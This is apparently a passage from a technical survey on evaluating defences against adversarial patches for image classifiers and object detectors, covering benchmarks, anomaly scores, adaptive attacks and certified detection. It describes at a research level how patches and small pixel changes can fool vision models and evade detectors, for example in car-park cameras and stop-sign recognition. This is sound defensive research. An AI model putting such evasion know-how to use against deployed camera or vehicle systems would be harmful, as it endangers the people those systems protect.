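At an accuracy of 79.9%, the share of attacks caught exceeds the share of clean images flagged by about 60 percentage points. The classifier might catch 60% of attacks with no false alarms, or catch all of them while flagging 40% of clean images.

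Kumar and Agarwal also added random noise to the test images, which lowered the ViT combination's performance by another five to six points. The noise also raised the attacks' success rate against the classifier ResNet-18 from 46% to between 77% and 78%. If sensor noise at night has the same effects, patch attacks on cameras will be both more likely to succeed and harder to detect at night.

An anomaly score built only from clean images still needs to be tested on unseen patches, because developers look at patches when they choose region sizes, layers and other settings, as they did for ODDR and AntiStyler. The score should depend less on those particular patches than a detector trained on them would, since it doesn't learn from any patch.

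### A test protocol

The operator sets the threshold on the calibration set and then leaves it alone. The test uses three groups of images.

| Test images | What to vary | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Clean frames from the camera in use, on days not used for calibration | Hour, weather, number of people | False-alarm rate, and the number of separate days |
| Harmless stickers, posters and printed T-shirts | The same sizes, positions and distances as the patches | Share that raise an alarm, separately from ordinary clean frames |
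| Printed patches from several held-out families | Size, position, distance, angle, light | Detection rate for each family at the fixed threshold, and whether each attack worked |

Testing on harmless pictures shows whether the detector responds to attacks or to anything unusual. If it raises an alarm on 92% of attack patches, 1% of ordinary frames and 90% of film posters of the same size, it is detecting printed pictures in general. That may be good enough in a car park where hardly anyone carries a poster, but outside a cinema it would raise too many false alarms to be useful. The harmless pictures should also include a plain grey square and a square of random noise.

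Developers should keep whole families of patches out of development and use them for testing. A family is all the patches made with one method, which tend to look alike. Holding out a few photographs of a patch isn't enough if developers have used other photographs of it. If they change the detector after seeing the results, they need new families for the next test.

The number of patch families limits what the test can show, however many photographs it uses. If the detector catches ten independent patches out of ten, the operator can say with 95% confidence only that it would miss fewer than 26% of such patches. That bound assumes the ten are a random sample of the patches attackers will use, which they aren't. An average can also hide a complete failure on one family. A detector that always catches five families and never catches a sixth has an average detection rate of 83%, but an attacker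 can evade it every time by using a patch from the sixth.

Testing each printed patch at three sizes, three distances, five angles and three light levels already requires 135 photographs. Pasting patches digitally into clean frames takes less work and can reveal obvious failures first, but the final results should come from printed patches.

### Printed patches in real places

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019), an early public collection of photographed patches, already had some of these features. It contains 1,011 pictures of 60 printed patches, each about 25 cm across, taken by twenty volunteers with their phones in public places. Each patch was made for an appearing attack on one of three object detectors, with a target such as an apple or a person.

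Braunegg and colleagues kept six patches for development and 54 for testing, and no photographer contributed to both sets. A defence tuned on the development set therefore cannot benefit from earlier exposure to the test patches or to their photographers' habits. The team also reported that unsupervised methods could flag patches as anomalies, which was early support for detecting attacks by how unusual an input is.

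The printed patches fooled object detectors much less often than pasted ones. Patches pasted into MS COCO photographs made the detector Faster R-CNN report a false object 77% of the time, compared with 38% for printed patches. For SSD, the rates were 65% and 17%. Size probably explains part of the drop, since the pasted patches filled 5% to 25% of the picture and the printed ones about 2%. The collection provides little evidence about steep angles, which appear in only 1.5% of the photographs.

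Yuan and Zhang designed AdvScene to vary the viewpoint without printing each patch and photographing it from every position. It reconstructs a real scene in 3D from many photographs, attaches the patch to the surface of an object in the scene, and renders the result from any position. They compared attack success rates in these renderings with the rates in their photographs of printed patches and in images made by the common method of warping the patch and pasting it into the picture.

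| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

Over all views, pasting was off by only about 6 percentage points, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. It was off by 60 points for close, oblique views, where the printed patch almost never worked. AdvScene was much more accurate at short range, but its estimates were too high at 3 metres or more, so Yuan and Zhang limited their main conclusions to shorter distances. Most people in a car park are farther from the camera than that, so an operator there still needs photographs.

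In a larger study, Yuan and Zhang rendered 2,457 views of each of 59 single-object scenes and 28 driving scenes. Patches worked best near the viewpoint they were optimised for. In the driving scenes the effect was lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. Larger patches worked more often but still failed at long range and steep angles. Optimising patches under rotation, scaling and perspective changes considerably widened the range of views from which they worked, but using only blur and noise hardly helped.

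These results measure whether an attack works, not whether a detector would notice it, but they show where detection matters most. Missing a patch seen edge-on from half a metre does little harm if the attack fails from there, but missing one at two metres could be serious. Testing with pasted patches may also overstate how well a detector works, because the pattern always faces the camera. AdvScene doesn't vary lighting or weather, so testing those conditions still requires a real camera.

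### The APDE benchmark

Zheng and colleagues built the APDE (Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation) benchmark to compare defences, and presented it at the ICCV conference in 2025. It covers 11 defences, 13 attacks and 11 object detectors. Eight of the attacks have a patch for every object detector, and the other five have one or two each, which makes 94 patches. They pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and MS COCO, producing 94,000 images.

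The main comparison uses hiding attacks, with each patch optimised against the object detector it targets. It covers nine defences without a proof. Among them, NAPGuard and Adyolo are trained to find patches as another kind of object, LGS looks for abrupt changes between pixels, Zmask looks for unusually strong activations inside the vision model, and DIFFender locates and repairs patches with a diffusion model. The table gives average precision for detecting people, in percent. The "lowest" column gives the worst result for any pairing of attack and object detector.

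| Defence | Attacked, mean | Attacked, lowest | Clean | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | – | 92.7 | – |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 | 89.4 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 | 91.4 | About 30 s |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 | 92.7 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 | 86.6 | 0.83 s |
| Adyolo | 63.1 | 26.6 | 92.7 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 | 92.7 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 | 87.9 | 3.4 s |
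| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 | 91.0 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 | 86.6 | 12 s |

The top three differ by only 0.6 points on average, so speed and worst-case results are better reasons to choose between them. NutNet could check about 14 frames a second and has the best worst-case result. PAD is far too slow for live video. NAPGuard barely lowers scores on clean images, while NutNet lowers them by 3.3 points on average and by 8.4 points with YOLOv7. Under attack, YOLOv7 did slightly better with no defence (65.1%) than with NutNet (63.7%).

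The jump from 30.7% to about 76% probably overstates what the defences achieve. Zheng and colleagues give separate results for five of the eight attacks that cover every object detector, and precision without a defence was 36.6%, 44.4%, 33.9%, 73.5% and 71.2%. Even if precision had been zero under the other three attacks, the average over all eight would be 32.4%, which is still above 30.7%. The 30.7% therefore seems to come from a different mix of attacks, models or images. On the five attacks alone, average precision is 51.9% without a defence and 76.5% with NutNet, a gain of 25 points rather than the 46 implied by the 30.7% figure.

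The remaining two defences, DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, come with proofs. With one patch from the T-SEA attack on each person, YOLOv3's average precision was 32.2% without a defence, 68.5% with DetectorGuard, 69.2% with ObjectSeeker and 87.4% with NutNet. Average precision doesn't measure whether a defence has a proof, so these figures leave out the main reason to use DetectorGuard or ObjectSeeker.

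Appearing attacks were easier to stop. Zheng and colleagues tested one on six object detectors, and both NutNet and PAD reduced the precision for nonexistent people to zero on all of them. Adyolo made the attack more effective on five of the six. It is a version of YOLOv2 that can label patches as well as people, and it labelled the attacker's pattern as a person.

### Locating a patch and restoring the detection

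Some researchers judge a defence by how accurately it locates the patch. The usual measure is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the defence's mask and the patch divided by the number in either. If a patch has 1,000 pixels and the mask covers 600 of them plus 200 pixels of background, the score is 600/1,200, or 50%.

In APDE, NAPGuard located patches far more accurately than any other defence. NutNet was only average at locating them, but attacks succeeded least often against it. The results for three attacks show that how accurately a defence locates patches is only loosely related to how well it stops attacks. Two of these attacks, GNAP and DM-NAP, use naturalistic patches that look like dogs.

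| Attack | NAPGuard: overlap | NAPGuard: precision | NutNet: overlap | NutNet: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 77% | 79.2% | 18% | 68.0% |
| GNAP | 11% | 81.3% | 39% | 80.5% |
| DM-NAP | 35% | 74.0% | 13% | 81.3% |

On DM-NAP, NAPGuard located the patch better but restored less. Covering half of a patch may be enough to break its effect, but even a perfect mask over a large patch hides much of the person, as it did with NutNet. Zheng and colleagues found that larger patches were easier to locate but led to lower precision after the defence.

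They recommend judging defences by the precision for the attacked object. This makes sense for a defence that repairs images, but one that raises an alarm still needs to be judged by its detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### Printed patches and informed attackers in APDE

Zheng and colleagues also tested the defences on 540 photographs of 30 printed patches. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of head-on, with precision 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Brighter light weakened the attacks and improved the defences. LGS and NAPGuard still worked on printed patches, but many other defences overtook PAD, because it often masked people along with the patches.

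PAD can therefore do the attacker's work, yet a test on pasted patches alone would have ranked it second.

Under adaptive attacks, which a later section explains, PAD's performance dropped the least, while SAC was easy to bypass. DIFFender was more robust than NutNet because it uses randomness, which makes it harder to optimise a patch against it. LGS failed against smoother patches. Zmask and Jedi were fairly robust because a patch that avoids strong activations or busy pixels also loses much of its effect.

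But the defences faced different kinds of attack. For Adyolo and NAPGuard, Zheng and colleagues optimised the patch directly against the defence's output. They couldn't do this with PAD, so they made the patch more similar to its surroundings. For five others, they reused adaptive attacks that the designers of those defences had published. PAD may therefore rank first partly because the attack on it was less direct.

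### Why naturalistic patches are harder to stop

NutNet raised precision by 31 points on T-SEA patches but by only 7 on GNAP patches, which are naturalistic. SAC did not improve precision on GNAP. Zheng and colleagues found little difference between ordinary and naturalistic patches in the amount of fine detail, meaning sharp changes between neighbouring pixels. This counts against the common explanation that naturalistic patches are harder to detect because they contain less fine detail and blend in better.

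They argue that the difficulty lies in the data distribution, meaning that naturalistic patches form a different population of images. Their evidence is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of how much two sets of images differ. A classifier called Inception turns every image into a list of features. Each set is then summarised as a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the distance is

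FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

With a single feature, this reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If one set has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 4 + 1 = 5. Two identical sets have a distance of zero. FID compares whole sets, so it can't serve as an anomaly score for a single frame.

Zheng and colleagues report these distances for patches optimised against Faster R-CNN. T-SEA, TC-EGA and AdvPatch (the attack by Thys and colleagues) are ordinary patches.

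| | T-SEA | TC-EGA | AdvPatch | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 0 | 75 | 57 | 102 |
| TC-EGA | 75 | 0 | 68 | 127 |
| AdvPatch | 57 | 68 | 0 | 91 |
| GNAP | 149 | 166 | 149 | 159 |
| DM-NAP | 155 | 173 | 152 | 156 |

The ordinary patches are close to one another and the naturalistic ones are far from all of them, so a defence trained on ordinary patches has had no examples similar to the naturalistic ones. The TC-EGA patch supports this explanation. It isn't naturalistic, but on YOLOv2 it was also far from the other ordinary patches, and NAPGuard's precision on it was only 47.5%, compared with 72.9% on T-SEA.

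The explanation does not fit the last column well for defences that learn mainly from clean images, as NutNet does. Naturalistic patches are farther from clean images than ordinary patches, so by this measure they should be easier to recognise as unusual. For patches optimised against the object detector DDETR, though, the distances are about the same for both kinds (108 to 112 for naturalistic patches and 94 to 111 for ordinary ones). FID also depends on Inception's features, and a patch that is unusual in those features may still be easy for an autoencoder to reconstruct.

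### What the benchmark's own figures suggest

Naturalistic patches also do less damage than ordinary ones, so a defence has less precision to restore. Without a defence, precision was 73.5% on GNAP and 71.2% on DM-NAP, compared with 33.9% to 44.4% on the ordinary patches. The figures below show the share of the lost precision that each defence restored, taking the 92.7% on clean images as the ceiling.

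| Attack | Precision lost to the attack | Restored by PAD | Restored by NutNet | Restored by NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 56 points | 66% | 56% | 76% |
| TC-EGA | 48 points | 59% | 74% | 49% |
| AdvPatch | 59 points | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| GNAP | 19 points | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| DM-NAP | 21 points | 62% | 47% | 13% |

By this measure, PAD did about as well on DM-NAP as on ordinary patches. NutNet did worse on both naturalistic patches, but by much less than the raw gains suggest. Only NAPGuard on DM-NAP came close to failing completely. The shares are approximate because the clean and attacked results may not come from comparable images.

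How natural a patch looks to people is also a poor guide to how well a given defence will locate it. For naturalistic patches, the overlap with NutNet's masks was 39% for GNAP and 13% for DM-NAP. For patches not designed to look natural, it was 44% for TC-EGA, 21% for AdvPatch and 18% for T-SEA.

Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on a wider variety of patches. On AdvCloak, an attack they had kept out of the training data, SAC's precision rose from 4.2% to 71.3% and NAPGuard's from 52.2% to 73.2%, while Adyolo's rose only from 18.3% to 22.4%. But more data doesn't always help, and when they retrained NAPGuard on the APRICOT photographs instead, its precision on AdvCloak fell to 43.9%.

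The advertised average improvement of 15.09 points covers seven attacks, five of which were in the training data. On the two held-out attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, the average gain was larger, at about 29 points, partly because SAC's starting scores were so low. But neither held-out attack is naturalistic, and the naturalistic patches, GNAP and DM-NAP, were both in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show that variety in training helps against a new kind of naturalistic patch.

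### Attacks that fail

Most of these tests measure an attack only by its effect on the vision model. In *SpaNN*, Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) built a detector that raises an alarm and tested it separately on patches that fooled the model and patches that didn't.

SpaNN adds up the output of the vision model's first convolutional layer into a single map M, where a patch tends to produce a dense cluster of high values. How easily the cluster stands out depends on which values count as high, so SpaNN tries 20 cut-offs, from 0% to 95% of the map's maximum. For each cut-off, it groups neighbouring positions above it into clusters and records four numbers: how many positions are above the cut-off, how many clusters they form, how spread out the clusters are on average, and how much that spread varies.

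The result is four curves that show how the picture changes as the cut-off rises. A small network turns them into a score between 0 and 1. The network is trained on both attacked and clean images, so this isn't purely an anomaly score.

For object detection, Byrd Victorica and colleagues trained SpaNN on the patch from Thys and colleagues and tested it on DM-NAP-Princess, a naturalistic patch it had not seen. They called an attack effective if the model missed at least one object it had found in the clean image. The naturalistic patch was effective in only 23% of the INRIA images, compared with 81% for the patch from Thys and colleagues. On ImageNet, they optimised a new pattern for each image. The table gives accuracy for single patches, where chance is 50%.

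| Test | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA, effective | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% |
| INRIA, ineffective | 92.1% | 81.8% | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| ImageNet, effective | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
| ImageNet, ineffective | 96.4% | 59.2% | 49.8% | 69.0% |

Themis and Jedi, as used here, cover a suspicious area and raise an alarm if the vision model's output changes. Covering a patch that had no effect usually doesn't change the output, so both methods do little better than chance on ineffective attacks on ImageNet. SpaNN does equally well on effective and ineffective attacks. Detecting ineffective attacks helps a guard because someone whose first attempt fails may move closer or come back with a better patch.

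SpaNN also has the better ROC curves for effective attacks. On INRIA, it caught more attacks than the four alternatives at a low false-alarm rate, with either one or two patches on each person. On ImageNet, only Themis matched it, and only for single patches. However, the figures printed in the paper are accuracies at each detector's best setting. By the formula above, 90.2% could mean catching about 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or catching all of them with a false-alarm rate of about 20%.

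The INRIA result for effective attacks also rests on few images. 23% of the 288 test images is 66 attacks, and the accuracies correspond to 119 correct answers out of 132 for SpaNN and 116 out of 132 for Themis. A difference of three images is too small to show which method is better.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version on clean images alone, using random numbers in place of attacked examples. This is closer to the situation of an operator who has no patches to train on. On INRIA, it classified 91.8% of clean and attacked images correctly with 50 cut-offs, about the same as the version trained on attacks. On Pascal VOC, a more varied collection, it classified 76.4% correctly with ten cut-offs and 62.4% with 50, compared with about 85% for the version trained on attacks. Without attacked images, the operator couldn't have known which number of cut-offs to use.

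They then tested SpaNN on 14 patches from another public dataset, none of which it had seen in training, and it again did better than NAPGuard. But the two parts of that dataset contain 828 and 584 attacked images and only 22 and 16 clean ones. With 22 clean images, one false alarm is a rate of 4.5%, and a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would raise none about half the time.

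## Attackers who know the score

In most of the tests so far, the attacker optimised a patch against the vision model and took no account of the detector. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Its designer wants an image x′ that meets two conditions:

the model errs on x′, and S(x′) ≤ t,

where S is the anomaly score and t is the alarm threshold.

The first condition doesn't require an unusual image. Patches tend to be garish, and so get high anomaly scores, only because of the usual way of making them. The second condition rules out some patterns but may leave a great many. A patch of 25 by 25 pixels gives the attacker 1,875 colour values to set, while the detector reduces the whole image to one number.

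Some attacks hardly raise the score even when the attacker ignores it. In *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) altered CIFAR-10 images to fool a classifier, without trying to affect any detector. They changed each colour value by at most 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. They then ran nine detectors on the altered images, with thresholds that flagged 5% of clean images. The detectors flagged between 4% and 13% of the attacked images, so some flagged attacked images less often than clean ones.

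### Small changes that overturn a score

Chen and colleagues also attacked the detectors themselves, both by making unfamiliar images score as normal and by making normal images score as unusual. The first attack can make a car accept a mailbox as a stop sign, and the second can make it reject a real stop sign. In a car park, the second attack could produce false alarms until the guards stopped responding.

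In the paper that proposed ALOE, the best existing detector tested missed 4.17% of unfamiliar images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. When both the familiar and the unfamiliar images were altered by up to 1/255, it missed 99.02%. To counter this, ALOE trains the vision model on images altered in the same way. Its best version missed 42% under attack on CIFAR-10 and 88% on the harder CIFAR-100. ALOE also requires retraining the vision model, which an operator who bought the model may not be able to do.

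Larger models trained on far more images did not solve the problem. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) tested how well a large vision transformer could tell CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Fort altered 128 of the unfamiliar images, again by at most 1/255, to make them look familiar.

| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.943 | 0.275 |
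| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP, which compares the image with words for familiar and unfamiliar things | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the reference images, so oddities unrelated to any particular class don't affect it. Fort found that using this score and averaging several detectors helped the most.

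These attackers only had to fool the detector, because an unfamiliar image has no correct label for the classifier to get wrong. An attacker using a patch also has to fool the classifier.

### Smoothing the score with noise

A detector called ROSS holds up better. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, designed it to make an existing score less sensitive to precisely tuned changes. ROSS makes 25 copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, and computes a confidence score such as softmax for every copy. It then takes the median m of the 25 scores and their median distance d from m. Stoica and colleagues expected the scores of unfamiliar images to vary more under noise, so d should be larger for them. The final score is

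S = min(c, m) + max(0, m − c) × (1 + 0.05/d),

where c is a value that 95% of clean validation images exceed. This is a confidence score, so a low value raises the alarm.

Suppose c is 0.6 and two images each have a median of 0.8. The first has a d of 0.01, so its score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.8. The second has a d of 0.1, so its score is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. An image with a median of 0.5 scores 0.5 regardless of its value of d.

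The formula therefore doesn't use d when the median is below c. If the operator sets the threshold at c or lower, which means flagging at most 5% of the validation images, ROSS flags exactly the same images as the median alone. Unfamiliar images were less stable only on CIFAR-10, where d alone had an AUROC of 0.70. Its AUROC was 0.34 on CIFAR-100 and 0.38 on ImageNet, so unfamiliar images there usually had more stable scores than familiar ones. On ImageNet without an attack, ROSS and the median alone both reached 0.84. Most of the benefit seems to come from the median.

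The amount of noise determines how much accuracy on unaltered images the operator gives up for resistance to attack. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 against an attack that makes unfamiliar images look normal, with GEN as the underlying score.

| Noise (standard deviation) | Detection rate, no attack, at a 5% false-alarm rate | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, changes up to 4/255 | AUROC, changes up to 8/255 |
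|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 68% | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 64% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 54% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 18% | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues chose 0.1. Under the strongest attack, plain softmax had an AUROC of only 0.04. The best version of ROSS reached 0.59 but caught only 18% of the attacked images at a false-alarm rate of 5%, compared with 60% without an attack. On CIFAR-100 under the same attack, every version of ROSS was below 0.5.

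The attacks in these tests targeted the underlying score, not ROSS. Stoica and colleagues briefly tried an attack on ROSS, but it was weaker, leaving the AUROC about 3 points higher. They attribute this to the noise, which makes it harder to work out which change to the image would help the attacker. But an attacker who knows about ROSS can still use the attack on the underlying score, so the best attack on ROSS must be at least as strong as that one. Their attack on ROSS was therefore not the best possible, and the figures in the table are upper limits on how well ROSS would do against the best attack.

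ROSS took only 11.4 milliseconds per 32-by-32-pixel image, compared with 9.6 for softmax alone, because the graphics processor handled all 25 copies at once. One full camera frame may already keep the processor busy, and 25 copies would then take much longer.

### What evasion costs the attacker

The best argument for scoring inputs is that attackers can get around the score, but may have to make their attack less effective to do so. Kalita and Singh measured this most clearly, using the score that measures whether a label survives small changes to the image.

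They make six changes: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. If L is the share of these changes that leave the label the same and D is the average change in the model's confidence, then

consistency = ½L + ½(1 − D).

An image that keeps its label under five of the six changes, with confidence moving by 0.1 on average, has a consistency of ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.87. The detector flags images with low consistency. Against an attack that ignored the detector and made pixel changes of up to 4/255, consistency had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.11 for the softmax score.

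Kalita and Singh then designed an attack that tries both to fool the model and to evade the detector. It maximises the model's error minus a weight times the instability of the prediction. When the weight is zero, the attack ignores the detector.

| Largest change | Weight on stability | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC of the consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 |
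| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 |

At a weight of 5, the attacked images looked more normal than clean ones, but the attack had lost nearly all its effect. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that an attacker must choose between fooling the model and fooling the detector.

The AUROC covers all the attacked images, though, including the 91% to 94% that kept their label, so the successful attacks might have been much easier to detect than the rest. For changes of up to 8/255, if the success rate (0.09) and the AUROC (0.05) cover the same images, the AUROC for successful attacks alone can't have been higher than 0.05/0.09, or about 0.56. So roughly one attack in eleven fooled the model, and the score was at best slightly better than chance at detecting those attacks. For changes of up to 4/255,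 the published figures aren't enough to tell how well the score detected successful attacks.

An attacked image also only needs to look normal enough to score below the threshold, not more normal than clean images. At a weight of 1 and changes of up to 8/255, 86% of attacks still worked. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.67 would mean catching about 4% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. By the same calculation, the detector would catch only 9% of attacks even when they weren't designed to evade it. Having to evade the detector therefore does hinder attackers, but perhaps only slightly at the thresholds an operator would use.

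Kalita and Singh tried only three weights and one way of combining the two aims, so it is unclear how widely the tradeoff holds. They ran 20 optimisation steps per image against four small networks trained on CIFAR-10. They say that stronger attacks may break the tradeoff, and they do not claim that the detector is robust.

### Whether patches face the same tradeoff

The attacks on ROSS and the consistency score spread tiny changes across the whole image. A patch changes few pixels but can set each to any colour, and the tradeoff could plausibly be either weaker or stronger for patches.

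It could be weaker because a patch attacker can change each pixel by any amount. With the weight at 1, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 raised the success rate from 70% to 86% while the AUROC stayed at 0.67. An attacker who can use the full range of colours, and print a larger patch if the first one fails, may satisfy both conditions more easily.

Detection could be stronger against printed patches because the pattern also has to work across changes in viewpoint and light, which leaves the attacker less freedom to evade the detector. Scoring by region should also make a strong pattern harder to hide.

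The few experiments on patches have mixed results. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' patch lost most of its effect when its colours were matched to its surroundings, and in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, patches that avoided Jedi also became weaker, but smoother patches defeated LGS. None of these experiments measures how a patch's effect changes over the full range, from patches designed without regard to the detector to patches that score as perfectly normal. An operator would need those measurements for printed patches and the score in use, with detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate for the patches that still fool the model.

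### Covering every place a patch could be

Some detectors offer certified detection, a proof that no patch within stated limits of size and number can change the model's output without raising an alarm, even if the attacker knows how the detector works. One way to achieve this is to cover each possible patch location in turn and compare the model's predictions.

In this example, the image is 6 by 6 pixels and a patch can be at most 2 by 2. A grey cover of 3 by 3 pixels fits in 16 positions. The image shows a cat, but an attacker has put a patch on rows 3 and 4, columns 3 and 4, which makes the model answer "truck". The table gives the model's answer for each position of the cover's top-left corner.

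| Row of corner | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | truck | truck | truck | truck |
| 2 | truck | cat | cat | truck |
| 3 | truck | cat | cat | truck |
| 4 | truck | truck | truck | truck |

In the four central positions, the cover hides the whole patch, so the model answers "cat" whatever the patch looks like. The detector raises an alarm if any of the 16 answers for covered images differs from the answer for the uncovered image. Even an attacker who knows exactly how the detector works can therefore avoid the alarm only if all 17 answers are "cat", in which case the attack has failed.

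The proof requires the model to classify the clean image as "cat" under every cover. If the model outputs "dog" whenever a cover hides the cat's ear, an attacker could put the patch on the ear and optimise it for "dog". All 17 predictions might then agree on the wrong label without triggering an alarm.

This requirement ties the guarantee to false alarms. *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes how existing detectors of this kind use the same consistency check to decide which clean images have the guarantee and which images raise an alarm. Every clean image that fails the check therefore lacks the guarantee and is also a false alarm. If 70% of a camera's clean frames passed, the false-alarm rate would be 30%.

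Larger covers save time but make the model more likely to make a mistake on a clean image, because they hide more of the picture. With covers of 4 by 4 pixels, four positions are enough to hide any 2-by-2 patch in the example, instead of 16, but each cover hides 44% of the picture instead of 25%.

### Minority Reports

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) reduced false alarms by ignoring isolated mistakes. They worked with small images, including handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and assumed the attacker could add one square patch of at most 5 by 5 pixels, anywhere and in any colours. Patches of that size fooled an undefended classifier on half of the clothing images from Fashion MNIST.

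The cover is 7 by 7 pixels and moves one pixel at a time, which gives 22 × 22 = 484 predictions for each image of a digit. Nine neighbouring cover positions completely hide a patch that is away from the image's edge. The simplest version of the detector therefore checks every 3-by-3 block of predictions and records a vote only if all nine agree. It raises an alarm if blocks vote for two different labels. One wrong prediction on a clean image can't cause a false alarm, because a vote for a wrong label requires nine neighbouring predictions with the same mistake.

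The full version replaces unanimity with an average. It discards the lowest of the nine confidences for a label, averages the other eight, and records a vote if the result reaches a threshold such as 0.9. At that threshold, a block with eight confidences of 0.95 and one of 0.2 produces a vote, whereas averaging all nine would give 0.87, which is too low. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

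McCoyd and colleagues trained their classifiers on images with a random square hidden, so that covering part of an image would cause fewer mistakes. For a large share of the validation images in three datasets, they could then prove that no patch within the size limit would succeed. The method still raises false alarms when a cover hides something important. Covers at many neighbouring positions can hide the same stroke of a digit and make it look like another digit, which produces the same pattern of votes as an attack.

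The cost is several hundred predictions per image. For CIFAR-10, whose pictures are 32 pixels across, the number rises to 676.

### CrossCert

An attacker can abuse a certified detector by triggering it on purpose. A sticker that changes the label of a stop sign will trigger an alert, but the alert doesn't give the car the correct label. CrossCert addresses this by combining two defences that can each recover the correct label in many cases.

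One defence has the model classify small pieces of the image separately, then outputs the class with the most votes. If a patch can overlap at most two pieces, it can change at most two votes. In Zhou and colleagues' example, a clean picture of a panda gets five votes for "panda" and none for "cat". A patch can reduce that to three to two at worst, so the answer stays the same. In general, if a patch can overlap at most Δ pieces, a lead of more than 2Δ votes is safe.

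The other defence, PatchCleanser, uses up to two covers at once. If the model's answers under single covers disagree, PatchCleanser takes each cover that gave a minority answer and adds a second cover in every position. When all the answers for one first cover agree, it outputs that answer. The proof applies to images that the model labels correctly under every pair of covers. If the first cover hides the patch, only clean pixels remain, so all the answers with a second cover added are correct. If it doesn't, one of the second covers will hide the patch and give the correct answer, so the answers can't all agree on a wrong label.

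CrossCert outputs the label from one defence and checks it against the other's. If no patch within the limits can make both give the same wrong label, any successful attack causes a disagreement, and CrossCert raises an alarm. For some images it can also prove that the output will be correct and no alarm will sound, whatever the patch looks like. Zhou and colleagues call this unwavering certification and achieved it for up to 44.68% of images on ImageNet, 52.50% on CIFAR-100 and 78.75% on CIFAR-10. CrossCert's ordinary detection guarantee covered slightly fewer images than that of ViP, the best earlier detector in their comparison.

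The unwavering figures also set an upper limit on the false alarm rate. A patch that matches the pixels beneath it leaves the image unchanged, so a guarantee that no patch will raise an alarm also covers the clean image. With the settings that gave these results, at most about 55% of clean ImageNet images, 48% of CIFAR-100 images and 21% of CIFAR-10 images can raise an alarm. The real rates may be much lower, but these limits are too high to assure an operator who needs a false alarm rate of 1%.

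Double covering can take many predictions. The 16 covers in the small example form 120 pairs, so testing every single cover and every pair takes 136 predictions. PatchCleanser doesn't need the pairs when all the single-cover predictions agree, so most of the extra work is on images where they disagree.

### Which mistakes a guarantee covers

A calibrated anomaly score guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on missed attacks, as Balachandran's tests showed. A certified detector guarantees that it will miss no attacks on the images it certifies, provided the patch is within the stated limits, but it does not limit false alarms.

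A certified detector also doesn't measure how unusual an input is. A film poster won't raise an alarm if the model's answer is the same with and without it. An adversarial patch that fails to change the answer may not raise one either, and unwavering certification guarantees that it won't. Detecting failed attempts requires an anomaly score or a detector trained to find patches.

Kalita and Singh guarantee that a prediction will survive any of six mild changes to the image, but the guarantee doesn't extend to attackers. They prove that if one of these changes alters the label, the top logit's lead over the next one was at most √2 times the size of the resulting shift in the logits. They measure these shifts on calibration images and certify a new image if its lead exceeds a high quantile of the results. With the error limit at 5%, this certified 23% of images, and in the worst of 84 runs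 0.3% of images were certified and still changed label. The guarantee covers only those six changes and assumes that new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, which an attacker's image is not.

### Certified detection in the car park

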